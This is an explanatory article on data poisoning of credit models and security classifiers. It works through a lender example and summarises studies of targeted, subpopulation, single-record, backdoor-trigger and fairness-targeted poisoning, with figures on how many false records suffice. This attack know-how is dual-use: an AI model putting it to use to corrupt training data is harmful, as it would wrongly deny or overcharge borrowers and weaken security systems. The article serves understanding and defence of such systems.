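# Consequences of data poisoning in credit decisions and security systems

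## How does false training data turn into harm?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or relabelling the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that its outputs are wrong in a way the attacker wants. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware scanners, face recognition systems and models that use tables of health and financial data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

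Lenders and security teams use machine learning models to sort people and files. A credit model separates applicants likely to repay from those likely to default, a malware scanner separates harmless files from hostile ones, and a face recognition lock separates staff from strangers. Based on the result, the bank refuses a loan or freezes an account, the computer runs a file, or the door opens, often without anyone checking. Much of the training data may come from outside the organisation using the model, from credit bureaus, data brokers, contractors or public upload sites.

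A false record harms few people while it is only in a training file. Its effect has to last through training, change a score and move that score across a decision threshold before the model's output causes someone to be refused a loan or lets an intruder in, and any of these steps can fail.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class. To build one, a lender collects past loans and labels each one "repaid" or "defaulted", the answer the model should learn to give. Training then adjusts the model's settings, called parameters, so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If a short job history counts against an applicant, that comes from a pattern in the records, not from a rule someone wrote. Anyone who can supply records can therefore change how the model classifies applicants.

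For a new applicant, the trained model produces a score, such as a 4% chance of default. The score has no effect until the lender picks a decision threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another. The best threshold depends on the lender's costs. Suppose a lender earns 60 dollars on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 940 dollars on every default. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the average profit per loan is 60(1 − *p*) − 940*p*, or 60 − 1,000*p* dollars, which reaches zero at a default rate of 6%. This lender should therefore refuse anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 6%.

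A false positive is a harmless case flagged as bad, and a false negative is a bad case passed as harmless. In lending, "bad" means expected to default, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to someone who then defaults is a false negative. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) links each error to a security goal. False negatives let attackers reach a system's assets, while false positives keep legitimate users from their normal business. An attacker can benefit from either error. In the paper's example of false positives, a merchant wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

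### What counts as poisoning

An availability attack makes a model worse for everyone. For example, an attacker might scatter wrong labels throughout a lender's training data. If the attack works, the lender cannot use the resulting credit model. (Barreno and colleagues use "availability" differently, for attacks that produce false positives.) A targeted attack changes the output for chosen people, files or groups and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

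A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A credit model with a backdoor might approve any application that names a certain employer. The attacker must influence the training data and later place the trigger in the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature on predictive models requires control of both.

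In a clean-label attack, whatever its aim, the attacker controls the content of training examples but not their labels. Malware detection is the natural example, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other outside process then label it.

Many wrong outputs have causes other than poisoning. Evasion and prompt injection, for example, both leave the training data unchanged. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when an applicant inflates an income figure or a malware author disguises a file. It affects only the output for that input, whereas poisoning corrupts the model used to assess every later applicant. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes during use, such as an uploaded payslip, and the model follows them.

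Accidental errors can be hard to tell apart from poisoning because the file may look identical. A clerk who enters 25 false defaults by mistake produces the same numbers as a fraudster who invents 25. A 2026 article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, argues for keeping the terms "bad data" and "poisoning" separate because the investigation, legal analysis and repair all differ. That seems right, though an applicant refused because of the false data is harmed either way. Accidental errors are also often scattered across the file. If 25 wrong defaults fall at random among 50,000 loans, a group of 1,000 borrowers will contain half of one on average, whereas an attacker targeting that group would put all 25 in it.

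### A lender with a 6% rule

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 past loans. It sorts borrowers into groups by risk and refuses any group whose past default rate exceeds 6%. This classifier is crude, but it is simple enough to check every step by hand. One group has 1,000 past loans and 40 defaults, a rate of 4%, so the lender approves applicants who fall in it.

An attacker now adds 25 invented loans to that group, all labelled "defaulted". The group's records now show 65 defaults in 1,025 loans, or 6.3%, so the lender refuses everyone in it. The poisoning rate, meaning poison records as a share of the whole training set, is only 0.05%. If 400 people from the group then apply, the lender turns them all away, although only about 16 would have defaulted and about 384 would have repaid. The incomes, debts and payment histories of those 384 people have not changed.

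The attacker even overspent, since 22 inventions would have been enough. For a group with *n* past loans and *d* defaults, facing a threshold *t*, the number of invented defaults must exceed (*tn* − *d*)/(1 − *t*). With the threshold at 6%, that gives:

| Past loans in group | Past defaults | True default rate | Invented defaults needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 22 |
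| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 43 |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 213 |

An attacker needs few invented defaults to get a small group near the threshold refused, but the height of the threshold matters even more. If the lender refused only groups in which more than half of borrowers default, the attacker would have to add 921 invented defaults to the same 1,000 loans. Lenders set the threshold low because one default wipes out the earnings on many good loans, and a low threshold takes fewer invented defaults to cross.

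In the reverse case, false data gets bad loans approved. Another group has 80 defaults in 1,000 loans, or 8%, and the lender refuses it with good reason. An attacker relabels 25 of those defaults as repaid. The rate drops to 5.5%, the lender starts approving, and about 32 of the next 400 borrowers default. Relabelling 20 defaults would have been enough, but an attacker who added invented repaid loans instead would need 334 of them, because each one barely changes the default rate when nearly all the loans on file are already repaid.

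### The attacker's problem in general

Arithmetic is enough for a table of default rates. With a model of many interacting parameters, nobody can read off what one extra record will do, and the attacker has to anticipate the result of training. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, whose test data include loans, write the task as one optimisation nested inside another:

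$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_p \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

The part after "subject to" describes the victim's ordinary training. $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the set of poison records, and $\cup$ combines them. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when a model with those parameters fits the records badly. The expression "arg min" picks out the parameters with the smallest loss, and $\theta_p$ stands for these parameters, which are those of the poisoned model.

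The part before it describes the attacker's problem. $D'$ is a set of untainted cases on which the attacker measures success, and $W$ is the attacker's objective, which increases as the model makes more of the errors the attacker wants. The attacker chooses $D_p$ to make $W$ as large as possible, knowing that every change to $D_p$ also changes $\theta_p$. The number of poison records is normally capped, and earlier studies rarely let the attacker control more than 20% of the training set.

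In the lender's case, $\theta$ is the list of group default rates, and training means calculating them. $D'$ is the 400 applicants, and $W$ is the number the lender refuses. $W$ stays at zero for up to 21 invented defaults and jumps to 400 at the 22nd.

The formula covers different aims depending on $D'$, which holds cases of every kind for an availability attack and only the cases the attacker cares about for a targeted one. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, writes the targeted version as a double minimisation, which fits an attacker who wants the output as close as possible to a chosen wrong answer. The survey also describes the search, which alternates between training the model on the current poison and adjusting the poison against the newly trained model. This takes a lot of computation for deep neural networks, so attackers approximate it. An attacker who cannot see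 the clean data can run the same procedure on a substitute dataset, but the result is less certain to carry over.

The 6% lender also calculates each group's rate separately, a weakness that many credit models lack. A linear model adds up weighted features and uses the same weights for every group. Poison records that push one group over the threshold therefore shift other groups in the same direction, and those groups' clean records counteract the shift. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured this resistance in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They attacked linear classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US census data, and recorded the fewest poison records that made the model misclassify half of a chosen group.

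When the two classes overlapped and many cases lay near the boundary, most groups were easy to attack. The hardest of the four that the paper illustrates took poison records equal to 3.5% of the clean data. When the classes were well separated, the four illustrated groups needed from just over 5% to just under 36%. Two groups of similar size lay about equally far from the boundary, yet one needed half as many poison records as the other. A better predictor than distance was how much worse a model must fit the clean data to misclassify the group.

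Bigger models may bring the lender's weakness back. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text data and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable to attacks on a group. They attribute this to a large model's ability to memorise small groups separately, which makes it behave more like a lookup table. The experiments did not use loan tables, so the result may not hold for the models lenders run on them.

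### From record to injury

The invented defaults harm applicants through a series of steps. The false records train a model, the model scores applicants, and the lender makes decisions based on those scores. The lender then acts on the decisions by refusing loans, which harms the applicants. The process can be interrupted at any step, and different people bear the consequences at each one.

The 25 fabricated loans were never paid out, so they should have no matching entries in the lender's ledger, and a simple cross-check would catch them all. But checking takes staff time, and a lender that bought its loan histories from a broker has no ledger to check against. If the fabricated records carry real people's names, those people may already be harmed by having a default on file that they never incurred.

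A false record affects the model only when the lender retrains on it, and the clean records dilute its influence. It is less likely to change decisions for a group of applicants if the group is large or its scores are far from the approval threshold. In some models, data from other groups also limits the effect. A lender that discovers the problem at this stage pays for little more than another round of training.

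With 20 invented defaults, the group's estimated default rate would rise to 5.9%. That estimate would be wrong, but everyone would still get a loan because it would remain below the lender's cutoff. A cutoff protects borrowers this way only when the decision is yes or no. A lender that sets interest rates by risk could charge the group more for each invented default.

A human reviewer can overrule a credit refusal if they have enough information about the applicant. A reviewer who finds steady income and a clean credit history in the file may do so, but one who sees only "group default rate 6.3%" has no grounds to disagree. Lenders automate partly to avoid paying reviewers and making applicants wait.

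A second control, such as another credit model, a second malware scanner or a guard by the door, may catch a wrong decision before it takes effect. The control has to be independent, because a second model trained on the same 50,025 records may well repeat the error. A lender that refuses only when two models agree will wrongly refuse fewer people but also approve more bad loans.

The harm depends on what the 384 applicants can do next. Some will borrow elsewhere at little cost, some will pay more, and some will go without. If other lenders rely on the same poisoned history, they will refuse these applicants too. In security systems, wrong decisions also cause the harm, but to different people. The loss falls on a machine's owner and anyone whose data is on it when a scanner passes malware, and on the people inside a building when a lock admits the wrong person.

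When the lender wrongly refuses the 400 applicants at a 4% default rate, it forgoes an average profit of 20 dollars per applicant, or 8,000 dollars. In the reverse case, when it wrongly lends at an 8% default rate, it loses an average of 20 dollars per loan, again 8,000 dollars. The lender loses the same amount either way, but the wrongful refusals also harm the 384 applicants who would have repaid, and its accounts don't record that harm. Barreno and colleagues model poisoning as a game between attacker and defender in which, for simplicity, every loss to the defender is a similar gain for the attacker. This model leaves out the refused borrowers, and a lender that minimises its own losses has little reason to consider theirs.

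The errors also differ in how long they last. In the reverse case, the 400 new loans enter the file with their true outcomes, bringing the total to 87 defaults in 1,400 loans, or 6.2%. If the attacker has stopped adding false records, the lender stops lending to the group at the next retraining. Wrongful refusals aren't corrected this way because refused applicants produce no repayment records. The group's default rate in the file stays at 6.3% until someone removes the false records, the lender discards its old data or good repayment data arrives from elsewhere.

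### Why overall accuracy can look healthy

The lender probably tests its model before using it, but the usual headline figure is accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, which can hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose a file contains 50,000 loans, 4% of borrowers in every group default, and the clean model approves everyone. Its accuracy is 96%. The poisoned model gives the same answers for 49,000 of the loans but rejects all 1,000 in the attacked group, so it gets 40 of those right instead of 960. Accuracy within the group falls from 96% to 4%, while overall accuracy falls only from 96% to 94.2%.

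An attentive lender might investigate a drop of nearly two points. With a group of 100 loans, the drop would be under 0.2 points, which the lender could easily attribute to a change in the economy. And if the lender tests the model on part of the same poisoned file, any invented defaults in that part count as correct refusals.

Experiments show the same gap in a trained neural network. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The attack added about as many poison records as the targeted group had members. The error rate rose by an average of 34 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups, and by about 1.4 points for people outside the targeted group. These five were the worst of roughly a hundred groups, so a typical group would suffer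 less, and the model predicted income rather than credit risk. The attack also needed far more poison relative to the group than the 6% lender's case did. Still, overall accuracy would have revealed little of the damage to those groups.

The same paper proves that, under its assumptions, any learner that decides purely group by group is inherently open to such attacks. The 6% lender is such a learner. The proof covers only automatic defences, and the paper suggests that a varied set of hand-checked test cases might get around it. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction between availability attacks, which usually show up in standard performance measures, and targeted attacks, which are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

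Reporting accuracy for each group on trustworthy data would expose the lender's error at once, since a fall from 96% to 4% is hard to miss. But someone has to choose the right group to check, and there can be thousands. Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 groups from one census dataset by combining at most three features at a time.

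## How could false records change who gets a loan and at what price?

In the example of the 6% lender, the attacker added 25 loans to the file. Few people could do that at a real lender, because several parties fill in a credit record at different times and most of them control only some of its fields.

Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, tested ten kinds of model on a public file of 32,581 loans, whose twelve columns give an idea of what a loan record contains. The applicant normally supplies age, income, years in work, housing situation, and the loan's purpose and amount. A credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders, supplies the length of the applicant's credit history and any past default. The lender adds a risk grade and an interest rate. Another column, the label, records whether the borrower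 defaulted on this loan, which nobody knows when the applicant applies.

A lender has to wait before it can label a loan as defaulted or not. A common rule counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower falls 90 days behind within a fixed period, so a loan made today may not become a training record for a year or more. Refused applicants never get a label, so some lenders use the current model's scores to guess how those people would have behaved. If that model is poisoned, its wrong guesses become labels for training the next one.

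### Who could write a false record?

A borrower who inflates an income figure to get a loan is attempting evasion. The false figure enters the training data only if the lender approves the loan and later trains on it, and the borrower controls the label only by repaying or defaulting. One such record has little effect on the model, but if many borrowers claim high incomes and then default, the model learns to treat high income as a weaker sign of repayment than it is, and honest high earners get worse scores.

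Some fraudsters invent people, often by joining a real identity number to a made-up name. They open small accounts, pay on time for months, then borrow as much as they can and disappear. The invented people look like ideal customers until then and like defaulters afterwards, so what a model learns from their records depends on when the lender collects its training data.

A ring of fraudsters that took out 22 loans in the lender's 4% group and defaulted on all of them would push the group over the threshold, just as 22 invented defaults would. The lender would also lose $940 on each loan, or $20,680 in total. If the ring only wanted the money, this wouldn't be poisoning in the strict sense, but the lender would still refuse the honest borrowers in the group.

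If a bank, phone company, debt collector or other firm falsely reports a missed payment to a credit bureau, the report can hurt the person named in it at every lender that checks that bureau. This can happen even when the lenders' models work perfectly, because the input is false. It counts as data poisoning only if someone reports false records on purpose to change what a model learns from them.

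Insiders who can edit loan outcomes are in the strongest position to falsify records because they control the labels directly. Relabelling 20 defaults as repaid was enough to get the 8% group approved. A data vendor, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could make the same change to thousands of credit histories before the lender receives them.

### Why is a credit model slower to poison than a spam filter?

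Rose and colleagues give spam filtering as a typical case of training on untrusted data. Senders write the emails, and users often label them without meaning to, for instance by moving one to the junk folder. An attacker can send messages, see whether the filter changes, and try again.

The same trial and error would take years against a credit model. A false loan that enters through the normal application process needs a plausible borrower, an approval and time to mature. The attacker must then wait for the lender to rebuild its model, which it might do once a year. To see whether the attack worked, the attacker has to submit more applications and infer what has changed from a few approvals and refusals.

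A bank will also usually have a separate team validate a new model before using it. The team can compare the new model's decisions with the old model's and ask for an explanation of any large change. It should notice a group whose approval rate falls from 100% to zero, if it looks at that group.

But slow retraining can also prolong the harm from any false records that get through. The bad model may stay in use until the next rebuild, and the records can remain in the file for several rebuilds after that.

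Validators also have to distinguish poisoned records from honest mistakes. Maurino introduced missing values, random noise, outliers, duplicates and wrong labels into the training data, at levels of 30% and 50%. Some of these errors raised certain models' F1 scores by up to 17%. The F1 score combines the share of defaulters a model identifies with the share of its default predictions that are correct. Errors in the same column could also make one model perform much worse and hardly affect another. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that the training data are sound. However, Maurino's errors were random, so the results are limited evidence of how deliberate poisoning would affect a model.

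### Can poison change the interest rate?

In an early experiment on loan data in 2018, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned models that predicted interest rates for LendingClub, a US platform on which individuals lent to one another. The experiments used only 1,400 of the dataset's 887,383 loans, split equally between training, validation and testing. Poison records made up 4% to 20% of the training data, so the highest rate meant adding about 117 poison records to 467 clean ones.

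The models were linear regressions, which predict a number instead of a class. One version, called LASSO, penalises large weights, so many of them shrink to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual rates. Because the gaps are squared, records far from the model's predictions can strongly affect the weights. A gap of 0.6 adds 36 times as much to the error as a gap of 0.1.

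The optimised attack started from copies of real loans whose interest rates had been moved to the opposite end of the scale. It then repeatedly changed both the features and the false rate of each copy in whichever direction made the model worse on clean loans. An earlier attack, which the researchers had adapted from work on classifiers, changed only the features and measured its success on the training data.

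With LASSO, raising the poisoning rate from 12% to 20% increased the mean squared error from 0.026 to only 0.027 under the earlier attack, but from 0.030 to 0.0376 under the best optimised attack.

These errors are hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled all interest rates to run from 0 to 1. The square root of 0.0376 is 0.194, so the typical prediction was wrong by about 19% of the range of rates, compared with 16% under the earlier attack. If, for illustration, rates in the data spanned 20 percentage points, the typical error would be 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 under the earlier attack. On a 10,000-dollar loan, an error of 3.9 points would change the first year's interest by about 390 dollars.

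But poison did not cause all of that error. The study describes the clean model's error on loans as already high, because interest rates don't vary linearly with the features. The extra cost to borrowers must therefore be less than 3.9 points, but the study shows the clean model's error only in graphs, so the exact amount is unclear. The error also goes in both directions, so some borrowers would pay too little.

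A lender also could not have used the model as it stood to set prices, because its features included how much of the loan the borrower had already paid off, which nobody knows at the time of application.

The attacker needed little knowledge. A simpler attack drew false loans at random from a distribution resembling the real one and pushed their values to the extremes. Against LASSO on the loan data, it did 11% more damage than the optimised attack and took about a hundredth of a second instead of 160 seconds. False loans designed using a substitute sample worked at least as well against LASSO as those designed using the real training data. Keeping the training data secret would therefore give a lender little protection.

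Controlling 20% of the training records is much harder. An insider or a data vendor might manage it, but ordinary applicants almost certainly could not. A defence proposed in the same study kept the error within 1% of the clean model's.

Jagielski and colleagues calculated what the models' errors would mean for people only in a dataset on doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and not for borrowers. At a 20% poisoning rate, the LASSO model's predicted dose changed by about 139% or more for half of the patients.

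### How much can one copied record do?

An attacker targeting a single applicant may need only one false record. Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest version of this attack in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. Suppose an applicant earns 41,300 dollars, has worked for six years and has never missed a payment, and the model correctly predicts repayment. The attacker writes a past loan with exactly the same figures into the data and labels it "defaulted".

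Two of the five models in the study, TabICL and TabPFN, are tabular foundation models. Their developers train them in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. A lender would then give the model a table of past loans, called the context, and a new application. The model predicts the outcome in one pass, without training on the lender's data. Because the context takes the place of training data, false records in it count as poisoning. The other three models, a random forest, CatBoost and logistic regression, train on the table of past loans.

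Alparslan used 30 public datasets and cut each to at most 3,000 records, of which up to 2,400 served as context or training data. He chose 1,480 target records and attacked each separately, replacing one to five random records with copies of the target. He counted only targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the share of these targets whose predictions flipped, across all 30 datasets and on one called "credit".

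| Model | One copy, all datasets | Three copies, all datasets | One copy, "credit" | Three copies, "credit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 3% | 90% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 15% | 73% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 93% | 20% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The wrong label caused the flips. When Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label, only one prediction flipped in the whole experiment. For TabICL and TabPFN, the attack changed the AUC on the remaining test records by at most 0.001 on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A bank that monitored only overall performance would therefore have missed the attack.

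Few of the datasets concern lending. Alparslan lists them by name and size without describing their contents. The "credit" dataset has 16,714 records and ten features, which matches a well-known public file on borrowers who fell seriously behind on payments. The "polish_companies" dataset appears to cover bankruptcies among Polish firms, and "creditcard" appears to cover card fraud.

On "credit", a single copy had much less effect than average on every model except the random forest and logistic regression. Those percentages come from only about 40 targets per model, so TabICL's 3% is a single flipped prediction. Lending data may therefore resist one false record better than most data, but one dataset is weak evidence, and the resistance had mostly disappeared by the third copy. On "polish_companies", one copy flipped 65% of TabICL's correct predictions and 70% of TabPFN's.

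### Why does one copy work?

The random forest consists of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random draw of the records, made with replacement. Any given record appears in about 63% of the draws. In the study, each tree kept splitting the records until every final group, called a leaf, contained only one label. A tree that drew the poison record must therefore give that record's label to any applicant with exactly the same figures. When the target applies, a majority of the trees, about 63 of the 100, will vote for the wrong answer.

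A lender can limit how finely its decision trees split the data. If every leaf had to contain at least 50 loans, the copy would be only one of 50 or more records that determine the leaf's prediction. Alparslan ran all models at their default settings and notes that predictions might change less often under stricter settings.

TabPFN also uses a weighted vote, in which each record in the context is weighted by its estimated relevance. In the predictions that one copy flipped, the copy received 31% of the weight on average, too little to decide the vote alone. But adding it also raised the weight of real defaulters' records, which had the same label as the copy, from about 11% to 45%. With three copies, the copies alone held 72%.

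TabICL turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its position relative to other records, and decides from the target's position rather than by a vote. A single copy moved the target towards the wrong class. Before the attack, about one of the target's 25 nearest genuine neighbours had the wrong label. In cases where the decision flipped, about 21 did after the attack.

CatBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones, so later trees keep adjusting to a false record that earlier trees did not fit. Its trees in this experiment had at most 64 leaves, so the target had to share leaves with many genuine records. That may be why CatBoost resisted better than the random forest, though Alparslan leaves open why its decisions flipped about as often as TabICL's and on different datasets.

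Logistic regression is a linear model, so the clean records counteract a false one. One false record among 2,400 changed the target's predicted probability by a median of 0.003. But logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models. On "credit", its AUC without attack was 0.774, compared with 0.835 for CatBoost.

A genuine duplicate of the target protects it, because the model then has two records that are identical except for their opposite labels, and nothing favors the false one. In a random forest, the two records share a leaf and their votes cancel out. Seventeen of the 1,480 targets had such a duplicate, and a single poison record did not flip the prediction for any of them in TabICL or TabPFN. Five poison records succeeded only against targets with three or fewer duplicates.

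Loan applicants can rarely rely on this protection, because two people rarely have exactly the same income, debts and history. None of the 50 targets in "credit" had a duplicate. Because duplicates are so rare, a lender could easily spot the attack by checking for exact copies before each decision.

### What happens at a lender's threshold?

Alparslan counted a prediction as flipped when the predicted probability crossed 50%. A lender with a 6% threshold would get different results, and those results would depend on the direction of the attack.

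Suppose an attacker targets TabPFN by copying a good applicant's record with the label "defaulted". When one copy failed to flip the prediction, the wrong label's share of the vote still rose from about 3% to about a third. These cases count as failed attacks in the study, but the 6% lender would refuse an applicant with an estimated default risk of a third.

Getting a bad applicant approved is harder than getting a good one refused. The attacker labels the copy "repaid" and has to bring the estimated risk below 6%. In cases where one copy flipped the prediction, the true label still got 23% of the vote on average, so this lender would refuse the loan. With three copies it got only 4%, and the lender would approve. These averages come from 30 very different datasets, so they can only suggest what would happen with loans. They are consistent with the calculation for the 6% lender, in which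 getting a group refused with false defaults took far fewer records than getting one approved with false repayments.

### Who has the access this attack needs?

The attacker in Alparslan's study can overwrite entries in the lender's data and knows the target's figures before they reach the model, but does not need access to the model. Alparslan points out that the attack is easiest for someone who records cases and their outcomes and also submits an application. At a bank, that could be an employee in loan servicing, a database administrator or a contractor who maintains the data feed.

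The two kinds of model differ in how soon a false record takes effect. If a foundation model reads a live table, the record takes effect at the next prediction. The employee can add the record, apply for the loan and then delete the record, leaving no trace unless the bank logs the context the model used for each decision. Alparslan notes that some data platforms already let such models run directly on stored tables.

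A random forest's decision flips more often, but the attack is harder to time. The attacker has to plant the copy before the bank next trains the model, perhaps months before the application, and the application must still match the copy. Attackers can settle the figures for their own applications in advance, but to get another person refused, they would have to predict that person's income, debts and age on the day they apply. The timing is easier when lenders retrain their models more often.

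A false loan record copied from a new application needs an outcome, even though the real application has only just arrived. The bank's ledger should contain no matching payment, so checking the record against the ledger could expose it. Nobody can make that check if the model's training table holds only features and labels, with no account numbers.

The experiment provides little evidence about larger datasets, because its tables held at most 2,400 records, while a large bank may have millions of loans. Some foundation models handle large tables by retrieving only the records most similar to the new application. An exact copy of the application would always be among them, but Alparslan did not test this.

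### Can an attacker move a whole group?

Copying one record changes one decision, so an attacker who wants many people refused loans needs poisoned data that affects a whole group, such as self-employed renters under 30.

Linear models resist poisoning better than the simple lender's table of default rates does. The best attacks on them start with the model the attacker wants, then look for records that would produce a similar one. Rose and colleagues first built a model that got at least half of the chosen group wrong while fitting the clean data as well as possible. They then added poison records until ordinary training produced a model that also got half of the group wrong. They repeated this with different starting models to find the smallest number of poison records needed.

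When the classes overlapped, the hardest group to attack among those illustrated required poisoning 3.5% of the data. In a file of 50,000 loans, that would mean 1,750 false ones. A fraud ring would struggle to place that many, but a data vendor could.

Rose and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiment on census data, the loss of accuracy differed by as much as 44 percentage points across ten groups. They looked for traits that would predict which groups were vulnerable, and found some that worked within a selected set of groups but were hard to generalise. A lender therefore has to measure each group's vulnerability and can't just list the customers at risk. None of these experiments used loan data. If the members of a vulnerable group share a sex or race, the harm could also raise a question under discrimination law.

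### Can a hidden trigger get a loan approved?

Borrowers who want their own loans approved could also use a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) opens with a scenario in which someone who wants a loan corrupts the model that predicts repayment, then later changes a few details in the application to activate the backdoor.

The tests used four public datasets, including one called "Loan". The models were mainly transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted to work on tables. The attacker could alter training records but knew nothing about the model. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker set one feature in some records to an unusual value and changed the label to the desired answer.

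Poisoned records equal to 3% of the original data were enough for a success rate near 100%, whichever numerical feature carried the trigger, with one exception across all the datasets and models. The trigger in this first version was a value outside the normal range, so a simple check of the file could find it. A stealthier version used ordinary values in three features, in a combination that no clean record contained. When each of these features took the lowest value found in the data, 0.4% or less was enough on the "Loan" dataset. For a file of 50,000 loans, that would be at most 200 records.

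Accuracy on normal records stayed almost the same. On "Loan", even the clean models were right only 66% or 67% of the time. If a borrower used the trigger and then defaulted, the bank would have little reason to suspect tampering, because its model often made similar mistakes anyway.

Pleiter and colleagues also ran tests in which they changed only the features and not the labels, and the attack success rate still exceeded 90% in most of them. This matters for lending because borrowers do not write their own labels. In principle, a fraud ring could take out loans that all carried the trigger and repay every one, planting a deceptive pattern through accurately labeled records.

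In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) extended the attack to categorical features, such as occupation or type of housing. They converted each category into a number based on how common it was, so they could calculate one small shift and apply it to every column. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most tests on five datasets, and it also worked on a commercial Google service that builds models automatically. In their main tests, the attacker could see the entire training set.

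Both studies placed the trigger directly into test records, which a real applicant may be unable to do. Applicants can choose the amount and purpose of a loan, and they can invent an income at the risk of someone checking it. But the length of a credit history comes from the bureau and the risk grade comes from the lender, so a trigger that needs exact values in those fields is useless to most applicants. An attacker who restricted the trigger to fields they control might need more poisoned data, since Pleiter and colleagues found that the required amount could differ at least twentyfold from one feature to another.

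### Refused, overcharged or lent too much

These experiments count wrong predictions, which can harm people in three different ways. The most obvious is being wrongly refused a loan, as the 384 good applicants were at the 6% lender.

Overpricing is harder to notice than refusal because the borrower still gets the money. Suppose the 6% lender stops refusing people and instead charges each group just enough to break even. The 4% group has 960 repaid loans and 40 defaults on file, and each default costs the lender 940 dollars, so the charge per loan must be 940 × 40/960, or 39.17 dollars. Each invented default adds 98 cents. Twenty invented defaults, too few to have gotten the group refused, raise the charge to 58.75 dollars. If 400 people borrow at that price, the 384 who repay will together overpay by 7,520 dollars.

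The lender receives that money, so overpricing looks profitable until customers start leaving for a cheaper competitor, whereas a wrongful refusal loses the lender some business. New repayment records will slowly correct the price. After the 400 loans, the group's recorded default rate falls from 5.9% to 5.4%, provided that the higher charge does not itself push some borrowers into default. If it does, the extra defaults will make the false price look partly correct.

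The third injury is approval of a loan the borrower cannot repay. A fraudster who uses a backdoor never meant to repay, and the lender bears the loss. An honest applicant may take the approval as a sign that the loan is affordable. When false data got the 8% group approved, about 368 of the next 400 borrowers repaid and probably benefited from the attack. The other 32 fell behind and may owe fees, lose whatever they pledged as security and find it harder to borrow again. Even if the lender later discovers the poisoning and cleans its training data, their defaults will stay on their credit files because they really happened.

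## Can poisoning make a lender discriminate?

The 22 invented defaults that got the lender's 4% group refused can lead to discrimination even if they don't include anyone's sex or race. If the group consists of part-time workers, most of them women, the false records will cause more women than men to lose approval, even if the lender never asks for an applicant's sex.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Before the attack, the lender approves 800 of the men and 780 of the women. The approved applicants include all 400 part-time workers, 100 men and 300 women. After the attack, the lender refuses those 400, so it approves 700 men and 480 women.

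Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable outcome:

$$\text{SPD} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0)\right|$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the model's decision, with 1 for approval, and $S$ is the applicant's group. SPD is an absolute value, so it measures the size of the gap in approval rates but not which group has the lower rate. In the example, it rises from |0.80 − 0.78| = 0.02 to |0.70 − 0.48| = 0.22.

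Some researchers divide the two shares instead of subtracting them. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the worse-treated group's share should be at least four-fifths of the other's. Here the ratio falls from 0.975 to 0.69, so a lender that had easily passed this test would now fail it.

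SPD doesn't depend on who would have repaid. The lender could bring it back to 0.02 by refusing another 200 men, which wouldn't help any women. Equalized odds, another common standard, compares only people with the same true outcome. It requires the model to approve the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would default.

### Poison aimed at a group

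The attack by Solans and colleagues has the same nested form as the general poisoning problem, but its objective is to make the model treat two groups differently. In lending, the attacker relabels a set of clean test cases, marking everyone in the disadvantaged group "repaid" and everyone in the advantaged group "defaulted". The attacker then searches for poison records that make the trained model as wrong as possible about these invented labels. The model is most wrong when it refuses everyone in the disadvantaged group and approves everyone in the advantaged one.

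This indirect objective is useful because the model's error on the invented labels changes gradually, while an approval rate changes only when an applicant crosses the threshold. The attacker can therefore adjust a poison record a little at a time and tell which direction helps.

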